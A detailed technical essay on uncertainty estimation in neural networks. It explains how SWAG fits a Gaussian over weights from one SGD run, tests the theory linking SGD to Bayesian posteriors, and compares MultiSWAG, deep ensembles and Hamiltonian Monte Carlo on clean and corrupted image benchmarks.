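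Current work often uses the looser Bayesian reading. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026), for instance, describes deep ensembles as an approximation to the posterior. Jordahn and colleagues write the ensemble as an approximate posterior made of $M$ isolated points. One refinement is to replace each point with a distribution that covers the good weight settings around it, and SWAG is one way to build such a distribution.

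## How SWAG turns one training run into a distribution over weights

SWAG extends stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an older method that averages the weights one network passes through during training into a single network.

Both methods rely on the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure. Each step of SGD computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss on a random minibatch of $B$ training images and moves the weights a little way against it:

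$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \hat g(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. One pass over the training set, called an epoch, takes hundreds of steps. Every minibatch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights jitter. Ordinary training lowers $\eta$ towards the end until the weights settle at one point.

SWA keeps the jitter going. The recipe comes from Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*:

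1. Train the network normally for about 75% of the usual number of epochs.
2. Continue with a fairly high constant learning rate, such as 0.01 or 0.05.
3. At the end of each epoch, add the current weights to a running average in which every snapshot counts equally.
4. Use the average as the weights of one network.

Averaging the weights can raise accuracy substantially. In one experiment, Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network, was trained on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate of 0.05 from the start. The individual snapshots reached around 65% accuracy, but the network with their average weights reached 81.7%. The gain is smaller with the normal recipe, where the accuracy of PreResNet-164, a 164-layer network, rose from 78.5% to 79.8% with no additional epochs.

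A simple model may explain why the average is so much better than the networks that went into it. Suppose that each of $d$ weights fluctuates independently around a good value with variance $\sigma^2$. A snapshot's squared distance from the centre is then about $d\sigma^2$, and when $d$ is in the millions it is almost never much smaller, so practically every snapshot lies on a shell around the centre. The average of 100 independent snapshots has a squared distance of only about $d\sigma^2/100$, which puts it ten times closer. Real snapshots from consecutive epochs aren't independent, so the true gain is smaller, but plots of the loss fit this picture. Ordinary SGD ended near the edge of a wide, flat region, and SWA ended near its middle. The SWA network often had a slightly higher training loss but still made fewer test errors. Izmailov and colleagues propose that the test loss surface is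 a slightly shifted copy of the training surface, so a central point is safer than one at the edge.

Averaging weights also approximates averaging predictions, provided that the snapshots are close together. Let $f(w)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to some class, and let $\bar w$ be the average of the snapshots $w_i$. Near $\bar w$,

$$f(w_i) \approx f(\bar w) + \nabla f(\bar w)^\top (w_i - \bar w)$$

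The deviations $w_i - \bar w$ sum to zero, so the second term vanishes from the average, and the mean prediction differs from $f(\bar w)$ only by second-order terms. To check this, Izmailov and colleagues saved networks during one training run in which the learning rate repeatedly fell and rose. Consecutive networks agreed on the label of at most 87.3% of test images, while the SWA network and the ensemble of the saved networks agreed on 95.3%.

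What SWA throws away is the spread of the snapshots. SWAG keeps it.

### Fitting the Gaussian and sampling from it

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, run SGD exactly as SWA does and record more about the path. Let $w_1, \dots, w_T$ be the snapshots. ($T$ now counts snapshots and $K$ will count stored vectors, not temperature and classes as in earlier formulas.) SWAG maintains two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares:

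$$\bar w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i, \qquad \overline{w^2} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i^2$$

with the squares taken weight by weight. The first average is the SWA solution. The difference between the mean square and the squared mean is the variance of each weight, which gives a diagonal covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \text{diag}\!\left(\overline{w^2} - \bar w^2\right)$$

A diagonal matrix treats the weights as independent, although in practice many of them move together. The full covariance matrix would record this, but for a network with a million weights it has $10^{12}$ entries. SWAG instead stores the last $K$ deviations from the mean. At snapshot $i$ the final mean isn't known yet, so the deviation is $w_i - \bar w_i$, where $\bar w_i$ is the running average so far. With the last $K$ deviations as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$, the second part of the covariance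 is

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\, \hat D \hat D^\top$$

"Low-rank" means that this matrix allows movement in at most $K$ independent directions, out of perhaps millions. The SWAG distribution combines the two parts:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\bar w,\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\right)\right)$$

The factor of one half is there because both parts contain the variance of every weight, and a plain sum would count it twice.

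To draw a network from this distribution, generate a vector $z_1$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and a vector $z_2$ of $K$ more, and compute

$$\tilde w = \bar w + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\, \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\, z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, \hat D z_2$$

The two random terms are independent, so their covariances add up to the covariance of $q(w)$. Because $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ is diagonal, its square root has each weight's standard deviation on its diagonal. SWAG never has to store the large covariance matrix. It draws $S$ networks in this way and averages their predicted probabilities.

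Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network with means and variances measured on training images. These statistics depend on the weights, so they must be measured again for every sampled network by running training images through it. SWA needs this only once, for its single network. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random 10% of the training images for each sample, and in a test on CIFAR-100 the NLL was significantly worse without the update. Jordahn and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with a different kind of layer, partly to avoid this step and partly because batch normalisation makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its minibatch, which violates an assumption behind the usual Bayesian formulas.

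The default settings are $K = 20$ and $S = 30$. In the original CIFAR experiments, training lasted 300 epochs and SWAG took one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160. The mean and the diagonal therefore came from about 140 snapshots, and the low-rank part came from the last 20. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues started from a pretrained network, trained it for ten more epochs and took four snapshots per epoch.

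One could skip the Gaussian and average the predictions of the saved snapshots. In the original tests, this gave a lower NLL than SWAG for VGG-16, an older 16-layer design, and a higher NLL for the two larger CIFAR networks. An advantage of the Gaussian is that one can draw any number of networks from it without storing every snapshot.

### A two-weight example

For a network with only two weights and three snapshots, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the mean is (2, 4). The mean squares are 14/3 and 56/3, and subtracting the squared means, 4 and 16, leaves variances of 2/3 and 8/3.

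The deviations from the final mean are (−1, −2), (0, 0) and (1, 2). With $K = 3$, the two parts of the covariance are

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.667 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.667 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and half their sum is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.833 & 1 \\ 1 & 3.333 \end{pmatrix}$$

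In all three snapshots the second weight is exactly twice the first, so their correlation is 1. In the SWAG distribution it is $1/\sqrt{0.833 \times 3.333} = 0.6$. The averaging has kept the variances at about the right size but cut the covariance in half, because only the low-rank part has any covariance to contribute. This isn't a quirk of the example. Whenever the two parts agree on the variances, SWAG halves every correlation between weights. (Here the result is 0.6 and not 0.5 because one part divides by three and the other by two.)

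For example, if $z_1 = (1, -1)$ and $z_2 = (0, 0, 1)$, the diagonal term is (0.577, −1.155) and the low-rank term is (0.5, 1), so the sampled network has weights (3.08, 3.85). The snapshots all lie on a straight line, and this network is well off it. SWAG has a variance of 3.63 along the line and 0.53 at right angles to it, even though the snapshots never moved in that second direction. Whether a small movement in such a direction is harmless depends on the loss there, which we can't tell from the snapshots.

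The example uses deviations from the final mean, whereas the original algorithm uses the running mean. If we leave out the starting weights, which the original algorithm also counts as a snapshot, the running means are (1, 2), (1.5, 3) and (2, 4). The deviations become (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 2), the low-rank part shrinks to 0.625 times its size in the example, and the final correlation is 0.48. The difference should be much smaller after 120 snapshots, because one more snapshot then hardly moves the mean. Some later work avoids the issue by measuring deviations from the mean of the last $K$ snapshots, including work by Jordahn and colleagues and *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026).

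### Why the path of SGD might resemble a posterior

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) argues that an optimiser's jitter carries information about uncertainty. A single weight is enough to show how the argument works.

Suppose the average loss per training image is $\tfrac{1}{2} a w^2$, with its minimum at zero and curvature $a$. The gradient is $aw$, and a minibatch of $B$ images adds noise with variance $c/B$, where $c$ is the variance of the gradient between single images. One step of SGD turns a variance $v$ of the weight into $(1 - \eta a)^2 v + \eta^2 c / B$. After many steps the variance stops changing, and solving for it gives

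$$v = \frac{\eta\, c}{B\, a\, (2 - \eta a)} \approx \frac{\eta\, c}{2 B a}$$

for small steps. If the loss is the negative log of the posterior divided by $N$, the number of training images, then the posterior is a Gaussian with variance $1/(Na)$. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, acts as the prior.) The two variances match if

$$\eta = \frac{2B}{N c}$$

With the right learning rate, SGD visits weights that are distributed like posterior samples, so running the optimiser is a way of doing Bayesian inference.

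For many weights, Mandt and colleagues need four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian, which is plausible because it averages over many images.
- Its covariance matrix $C$ is the same everywhere in the region that SGD visits, and the noise reaches every direction.
- The steps are small enough to treat the path as continuous.
- The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

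SGD then settles into a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies $\Sigma A + A \Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B} C$, where $A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The learning rate that brings this Gaussian closest to the posterior is

$$\eta^* = \frac{2B}{N} \cdot \frac{d}{\text{tr}(C)}$$

"Closest" can still be far away, because one number cannot fix the shape of a distribution. Consider a direction with curvature $a$, and suppose that the noise doesn't couple it to other directions. The one-weight formula then applies to it, and the result depends on how the noise varies with the curvature:

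| Gradient noise $c$ | Variance of SGD | Variance of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | Proportional to $1/a$ | Proportional to $1/a$ |
| Proportional to $a$ | Equal in all directions | Proportional to $1/a$ |
| Proportional to $a^2$ | Proportional to $a$ | Proportional to $1/a$ |

The top row is the favourable case, where the spread of SGD has the same shape as the posterior. But Mandt and colleagues derive the middle row for a correct model with plentiful data, since $C$ then equals $A$. In that case SGD spreads equally in every direction, so its spread gives no information about which directions the data leave uncertain. In the bottom row, SGD spreads most where the posterior is narrowest.

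Their experiments also show that the theory can predict SGD's spread accurately even when that spread doesn't match the posterior. On linear and logistic regression problems with 3 to 11 input features, the measured spread agreed very well with the theory. But on a protein-structure dataset, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior (zero for a perfect match) was 1,001 with the best single learning rate. Replacing the learning rate with a full matrix, which gives each direction its own step size, reduced the divergence to 1.8. That matrix has $d^2$ entries, which is too many for image classifiers.

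Under the most optimistic assumptions, if one averages all the weights visited during each pass over the data, the covariance of these averages across passes is nearly that of the posterior. SWAG instead estimates the covariance from individual snapshots of the weights. Maddox and colleagues tried estimators based on averages over blocks of steps and saw no improvement, which suggests that the assumptions fail for deep networks in other ways too.

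### Testing the theory on deep networks

Maddox and colleagues checked the assumptions directly and reported that the theory behind their method doesn't hold for the networks they used it on.

Maddox and colleagues computed the theory's predicted learning rate, $\eta^*$, for VGG-16 and PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. It was about 4, more than ten times too large, since practical learning rates are 0.1 or lower. The error likely comes from $d$, which counts every weight, because in a network with far more weights than it needs, the gradient noise probably reaches only some of the directions. They suggest replacing $d$ with an effective number of weights, which would lower the predicted rate. The total gradient noise $\text{tr}(C)$ did stay nearly constant while the learning rate was constant, as the second assumption requires, though this doesn't prove that the whole matrix is constant.

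The Hessian was a more basic problem. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions, and all of them must be positive for the loss to be bowl-shaped. For a fully trained PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, they ranged from −272 to 3,580. The loss therefore curves downwards in at least one direction, and the formula $1/(Na)$ would assign that direction a negative variance. Other research found directions in which the loss is completely flat, where a Gaussian posterior would be infinitely wide without a prior.

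The quadratic approximation of the loss may still hold along the path SGD takes. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) pushed the weights of a small synthetic problem away from a minimum and let SGD bring them back. The true loss stayed close to the approximation throughout, apparently because the path avoided the flat and strongly non-linear directions.

Maddox and colleagues based their empirical case for SWAG on a similar observation. They computed the main directions of the SWAG covariance for PreResNet-164, along which the snapshots spread the most, and plotted the training loss as they moved the weights away from the SWA solution in each direction. The loss rose more slowly in directions to which SWAG assigned a larger variance. In the planes spanned by the first and second directions, and by the third and fourth, the loss contours aligned well with the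 Gaussian. Plots for other networks and for CIFAR-10 were similar.

This is decent evidence that the Gaussian has roughly the right shape in the directions it covers, whether or not the theory explains why. The low-rank part is essential to that shape. If a million weights move together, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance along their common direction is a million times $\sigma^2$, but a diagonal covariance matrix gives it only $\sigma^2$. When Maddox and colleagues repeated the test with the diagonal part alone, they found almost no variance in the main directions.

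The plots give no evidence about the other directions, which are far more numerous. About 140 snapshots can differ from their mean in at most 139 independent directions. In a space of a million weights, a random direction has on average only 20 millionths of its squared length in the span of 20 deviation vectors. The low-rank part therefore adds almost no variance in such a direction, and the diagonal part adds only the small variance of a typical single weight. A posterior would be wide in any direction that the data don't constrain, so Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in random directions.

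The SWAG paper cites research in which SGD's path stayed within the directions of highest curvature, where predictions change fastest. If this holds for SWAG's training run, the missing directions barely affect predictions on the training images. But a direction that leaves every training prediction unchanged may still change the prediction for an unfamiliar image.

Other evidence on the shape itself points the other way. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) measured the spread of SGD along its principal directions and found the largest variance where the loss was sharpest, as in the bottom row of the table. The result held for different minibatch sizes and learning rates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes the flatness measure as the distance between the two points, one on either side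 of the minimum, at which the loss has risen to $e$ times its lowest value. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives the same inverse relation between variance and flatness for networks without non-linear units. In that analysis, the fluctuations of a single-layer network become round only when data are very plentiful, which fits the middle row.

Maddox and colleagues anticipated the objection that an optimiser should bounce around most in steep directions. They replied by simulating SGD on the function $(x+y)^2 + 0.05\,(x-y)^2$, which is 20 times more curved in one direction than in the other, and SGD spread more in the flat direction. But they gave the gradients equal noise in all directions, so the simulation only reproduces the top row and doesn't show which row a real classifier belongs to. The measurements may conflict because they cover different time scales.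 SWAG compares snapshots taken an epoch apart over many epochs, while the inverse relation comes from weight movement within a shorter window. I don't think the loss plots settle the matter.

### Why the amount of uncertainty has to be tuned

According to the formula $v \approx \eta c / (2Ba)$, the variance depends partly on training settings that are unrelated to how much uncertainty the data leave about the weights. Doubling the learning rate or halving the minibatch size doubles the variance. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier steps to each new one, also changes the scale. At the common setting of 0.9, the predicted variance is ten times what it would be without momentum at the same learning rate.

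The formula doesn't include the size of the training set, $N$, which should matter. Both $a$ and $c$ are averages per image, so ten times as many images would leave the spread of SGD about the same, while the posterior variance $1/(Na)$ would fall by a factor of ten. SGD gives the right amount of uncertainty only if someone adjusts the learning rate to $N$, and the formula for that adjustment is the one that failed on deep networks.

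One therefore chooses the learning rate by trial and error, looking for the highest likelihood on validation images. Jordahn and colleagues ran SWAG at 21 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 for each of their image classifiers and kept the best. They chose a separate learning rate for SWA, since the setting that gives the best average network need not give the best distribution around it. A learning rate that is too low can go unnoticed because accuracy remains good. If the weights barely move, every sampled network resembles the SWA solution and the estimated uncertainty is close to zero. Taking more snapshots can partly compensate. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025), which applies SWAG to simulated particle paths, recommends judging the learning rate and the number of snapshots together, because they jointly determine how much of the weight space SGD explores.

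Another way to adjust the uncertainty is to rescale the covariance after training. Maddox and colleagues tested several values for the factor that SWAG sets to one half, using Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. Factors below 1 worked better. The best were 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.5 came out ahead over repeated runs. This agrees with the double-counting argument, but the test covered only one network and one dataset. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) writes the factor as a free parameter, which seems more accurate.

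Maddox and colleagues list SWAG's not needing a validation set as an advantage over temperature scaling. That is true if one reuses SWA's learning rate, as they did, but hardly true if one tunes SWAG carefully. Jordahn and colleagues remark that such tuning is itself a form of calibration. A fair comparison would give the competing methods the same validation images. Tuning on these images also has the same limit as temperature scaling, because the amount of uncertainty that suits familiar images may not suit unfamiliar ones.

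The rank $K$ and the number of samples seem to matter less. On CIFAR-100 with a 56-layer network, SWAG with 30 samples matched the accuracy of SWA at both rank 20 and rank 140. But this result is weak evidence about uncertainty, because SWA reaches the same accuracy with no covariance.

Extra SWAG samples bring the same diminishing returns as extra ensemble members because they are independent draws from one distribution. Three samples give two thirds of the possible improvement in the expected Brier score, and 30 give 97%. In tests with Wide ResNet-28-10, about 3 samples were enough to match the NLL of SWA, and accuracy stabilized at around 30 samples. Jordahn and colleagues combined 20 SWAG distributions in one ensemble and saw no gains beyond 200 samples in total, or ten from each.

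SWAG can also fail when the training set is tiny. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) ran it 50 times on small regression problems and counted a run as failed if the loss became undefined or fewer than two snapshots were available. With 30 training examples, 58% to 88% of runs succeeded, depending on the dataset. With 200 or more, at least 94% did. In the successful runs on very little data, the weights tended to drift instead of staying near a minimum, which inflated the variance. Standard image benchmarks have tens of thousands of training images, so the usual difficulty there is choosing the learning rate.

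## One region of weight space or several: diversity and MultiSWAG

The loss surface of a neural network has many low regions, or basins, and a training run normally settles in one of them. However it is tuned, SWAG samples networks near the path of a single run, so it describes one basin in some detail. A deep ensemble usually has one network in each of several basins.

Distance between networks in weight space is useful only if their predictions differ. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network along with all their connections changes the weights a lot, but the network still computes exactly the same function.

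### Predictions from one training run and from several

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained two small convolutional networks (64% and 71% accurate) and a 20-layer residual network (90%) on CIFAR-10, each from several random starts. They compared pairs of networks by the angle between their weight vectors and by the share of test images they labelled differently. Networks saved at different points of one run were similar on both measures. Networks from separate runs ended with weight vectors almost at right angles, and their predictions differed much more than those within a run.

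*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* sampled networks near each trained network by moving in random directions, using dropout, or drawing from a diagonal or low-rank Gaussian. The two Gaussians resemble the diagonal and low-rank parts of SWAG's covariance. In a two-dimensional map of the predictions, the sampled networks stayed close to the training run they came from and never overlapped with another run.

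A sampling method can always get more disagreement by making its networks worse, so Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy and worked out two limits. Take a reference network with accuracy $a^*$ and another with accuracy $a$ on a task with $C$ classes. If their errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly over the classes, the share of images on which they disagree is

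$$d_{\text{upper}} = (1-a^*)\,a + a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

If the second network is just the reference network with some of its labels changed at random, the share is

$$d_{\text{lower}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C a^* - 1}$$

For ten classes, with one network at 90% accuracy as the reference and a second at 85%, the upper and lower limits on disagreement are 23.3% and 5.6%. At the lower limit, all of the disagreement comes from damage to the network. Separately trained networks disagreed more at a given accuracy than networks from any of the four sampling methods, although they stayed below the upper limit. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with more powerful networks.

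The difference was also large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues took five networks from each method, all trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how far their predictions for SVHN images diverged from the average prediction. The mean of these divergences equals the mutual information. (The printed formula sums them without dividing by five, but that would scale every figure equally.)

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
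|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Points along one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

A tuned SWAG distribution would probably produce more disagreement than 0.087. Fort and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to the last steps of ordinary training, when the learning rate falls, whereas SWAG keeps it high so that the weights spread out. I doubt that tuning would close the more than fourfold gap, but this experiment doesn't test that.

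Variety between training runs comes more from the initial weights than from the order of the images. Restarting the learning rate within one run doesn't fully replace starting from new weights. Fort and colleagues tested a sampler that raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles to reach new basins. On both CIFAR datasets, three cycles of one run gave less varied predictions than separate runs.

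The basins that separately trained networks reach may be parts of one connected region. The loss is high on the straight line between two trained networks, but there is usually a curved path between them along which it stays low. Fort and colleagues built such a path and found that accuracy hardly changed along it, while the predictions gradually changed from one network's to the other's. If the basins are connected, SWAG's limitation is that its Gaussian covers only a small piece of the region.

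The contrast may also depend on network width. In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) generated images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network and compared those images between networks. As they widened the networks, diversity between basins fell and diversity within them rose. Fort and colleagues found a wider gap in more powerful networks, but they Measured predictions rather than learned features, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the effect of width is a reason not to assume that results from small networks carry over to larger ones.

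### Adding local spread to each ensemble member

One can also combine the two methods. Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG, which runs SWAG from $M$ separate random starts and mixes the resulting Gaussians with equal weights:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}\!\left(w;\; \bar w_m,\, \Sigma_m\right)$$

Here $\bar w_m$ is the SWA solution of run $m$ and $\Sigma_m$ is its SWAG covariance. MultiSWAG predicts by drawing the same number of networks from each Gaussian and averaging their probabilities. With ten runs and 20 samples from each, it evaluates 200 networks on every image, whereas a deep ensemble evaluates ten.

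MultiSWA omits MultiSWAG's local spread and averages the predictions of only the $M$ SWA solutions, so it takes no more compute to run than a deep ensemble. Fort and colleagues had already suggested averaging the weights within each run before ensembling. Wilson and Izmailov consider SWA's learning rate schedule the crucial difference, because it leads each run towards a flat region.

The variance formula for the Brier score helps explain why a new basin is worth more than another sample from an old one. Let $B$ be the variance of a basin's average prediction from one training run to the next, and $W$ the variance of predictions among networks from the same basin. With $M$ basins and $S$ samples from each, the expected score is

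$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}] = \text{Brier}_\infty + \frac{B}{M} + \frac{W}{MS}$$

Suppose $B$ is 0.04 and $W$ is 0.01. With 200 samples from a single basin, the score is 0.04005 above its limit, because sampling within one basin doesn't reduce $B$. With ten networks from ten basins, the excess falls to 0.005. Taking 20 samples from each of the ten basins lowers it to 0.00405, a fairly small improvement for 20 times as many networks.

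Local sampling can remove at most $W/M$, so it matters less as the ensemble grows. This fits the later finding by Jordahn and colleagues that large plain ensembles match or beat ensembles with local spread on in-distribution images. The formula applies only roughly to that comparison, because a plain ensemble member is the end point of training, not a random draw from a SWAG distribution.

MultiSWA might do well because an SWA network predicts nearly the same as an average over nearby networks, so one network per basin can give most of the benefit of a large $S$. Where predictions are strongly non-linear in the weights, the SWA network approximates that average less well, and sampling should help more.

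### Results on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), the early reference benchmark for corrupted images, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods on classification problems as the test data moved away from the training data. They knew of no earlier rigorous, large-scale comparison of this kind. Deep ensembles were a very strong baseline for both accuracy and calibration. Wilson and Izmailov objected to the conclusion that ensembles therefore beat Bayesian methods, because each Bayesian method in the benchmark concentrated on a single basin.

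Wilson and Izmailov replicated the setup and added MultiSWA and MultiSWAG. They trained a 20-layer network (PreResNet-20) on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 16 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions included noise, blur, digital distortions and weather effects. They gave every method the same training budget of up to ten separately trained models, and drew 20 networks from each SWAG distribution.

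With only a few trained models, both MultiSWA and MultiSWAG typically had a much lower NLL than the deep ensemble. With more models, the advantage depended on how severe the corruption was. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG still had a clearly lower NLL than both other methods even with many models, and trends were similar for other corruptions. MultiSWAG also had the lowest ECE at high severity with ten models.

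MultiSWA isolates how much of this gain comes from moving each member to its SWA mean. With few models, that step alone was enough to beat the deep ensemble at every level of blur, so a better centre accounts for a real part of the gain. The local spread added a further part, mainly under heavy corruption. Wilson and Izmailov published the NLLs only as curves, so the split can't be calculated exactly.

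Part of MultiSWAG's lead may also come from lower confidence. Networks tend to be overconfident on badly corrupted images, and averaging 20 varied samples per basin lowers confidence. A higher temperature would do the same for a deep ensemble, but the comparison didn't use the best temperature for each method. Lower confidence could also explain MultiSWAG's lower ECE at high severity, so the experiment doesn't show whether MultiSWAG is better at distinguishing hard corrupted images from easy ones.

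Fort and colleagues also found that ensembling and local sampling complement each other on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, with ensembling contributing more. But they noticed that weight averaging and local sampling helped less when the individual networks had reached better solutions. Tests on weak or hastily trained networks therefore probably overestimate the benefit of these two methods.

A later comparison, *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022), didn't reproduce MultiSWA's advantage. It used ensembles of 50 networks with 20 layers each. Averaged over 16 corruptions and five severities, the plain ensemble had an accuracy of 78.5% and an NLL of 0.647, compared with 77.4% and 0.690 for MultiSWA. The result is not conclusive, because Balabanov and colleagues reported the MultiSWA settings that came closest to a Bayesian reference,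 not those with the best NLL. Their ensembles were also far larger than the small ones in which Wilson and Izmailov saw the largest gains. MultiSWA's advantage thus seems to depend on tuning and ensemble size, and the evidence for MultiSWAG on corrupted images still comes mostly from the 2020 experiments.

Wilson and Izmailov also trained 18-layer networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, in some cases after randomly changing 10% or 20% of the training labels. The test error of ordinary networks fell, rose and fell again as the width grew, a pattern known as double descent. SWAG reduced the rise and MultiSWAG removed it. The comparison left out plain deep ensembles, so it doesn't show that the local spread was needed to remove the rise.

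### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Wilson and Izmailov's argument for MultiSWAG is that several basins with local spread come closer to the true Bayesian average. One can test such a claim only with a good approximation of that average, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) provides one at enormous cost. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a surface whose height is the negative log of the posterior:

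1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, computing the gradient on the whole training set at each step.
3. Accept or reject the end point with a probability that corrects for the errors of the simulation.
4. Record the resulting position as a sample and start again with a new momentum.

If the chain runs for long enough, its samples follow the posterior exactly. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran three long chains for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, using 512 specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240.

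They then compared HMC with methods that need less compute, using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images on which both methods give the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, so predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.2 apart. For the HMC row in the table, they compared one chain with the other two.

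| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Total variation, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| SGHMC with cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
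| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

SGLD and SGHMC are samplers that use minibatches and added noise, and variational inference here fits one Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. The deep ensemble was clearly closer to HMC than variational inference was, and about as close as SGLD. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that an ensemble can be a better Bayesian approximation than some methods that are called Bayesian. The ensemble still agreed with HMC much less than the HMC chains agreed with each other.

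This image comparison didn't include SWAG, and the evidence on related methods is incomplete. Balabanov and colleagues used the published HMC chains to measure agreement with HMC, which was 92.5% for a plain ensemble and 92.3% for MultiSWA on CIFAR-10, and 71.4% and 70.3% on CIFAR-100. Replacing each member with its SWA mean therefore didn't bring the ensemble closer to HMC, even though the MultiSWA settings were chosen for closeness to it.

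*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) reports that a combination of MultiSWAG and SGLD came second in a 2021 competition on approximating HMC, with an agreement of 77.8% on CIFAR-10 against 78.7% for the winner. The published ranking of the top three contains no plain deep ensemble, so it doesn't show how much MultiSWAG's local spread contributed. *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (2022) found that deep ensembles came closest to HMC among the methods it tested, while ordinary SWAG tended to underestimate uncertainty, as one would expect from a method confined to one basin. These regression results may not carry over to images.

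The most surprising result is that HMC, which had the best accuracy and likelihood on clean CIFAR-10, was the worst method on CIFAR-10-C. At high severity, even a single ordinary network did better. Balabanov and colleagues saw the same trade-off in ensembles trained with dropout and tuned to match HMC. These agreed with HMC more often than plain ensembles did, but were less accurate on corrupted images (76.3% against 78.5%).

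Deep ensembles' robustness to corruption in the earlier benchmark therefore can't be explained simply by their being closer to the Bayesian average, since the method closest to that average is less robust. Similarly, MultiSWAG's lower NLL on blurred images is useful in practice but isn't evidence that it approximates the posterior more faithfully. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that a sharpened posterior, which gives more weight to the best-fitting networks, was considerably more robust.

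The chains also may not have explored the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues measured $\hat R$, a standard diagnostic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 if the chains sample the same distribution. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 but very large for some weights, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions in weight space. They argue that only the predictions matter, and that those show no evidence of poor mixing. However, the table shows that one chain disagreed with the other two on 6% of clean images and 14% of corrupted ones. Also, no diagnostic can detect a region that none of the chains has visited.

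Predictions varied within a single HMC chain, and for some test images the probability of the true class swung between almost 0 and almost 1. With the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated basins, so there must be connected regions that contain very different functions, as the curved low-loss paths already suggested. In principle, a method could find much of an ensemble's diversity without separate random starts if it explored far enough, but SWAG's Gaussian doesn't extend that far.

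Gillis and Trappenberg still treat these chains as the gold-standard reference in their 2026 survey, and nothing better seems to exist for networks of this size. But the disagreement between the chains is far larger than the 0.2-percentage-point gap between the plain ensemble and MultiSWA on CIFAR-10, so the reference is too coarse to rank methods that are nearly tied. It also applies to only one prior and to training without data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images), whereas most practical image classifiers use augmentation.

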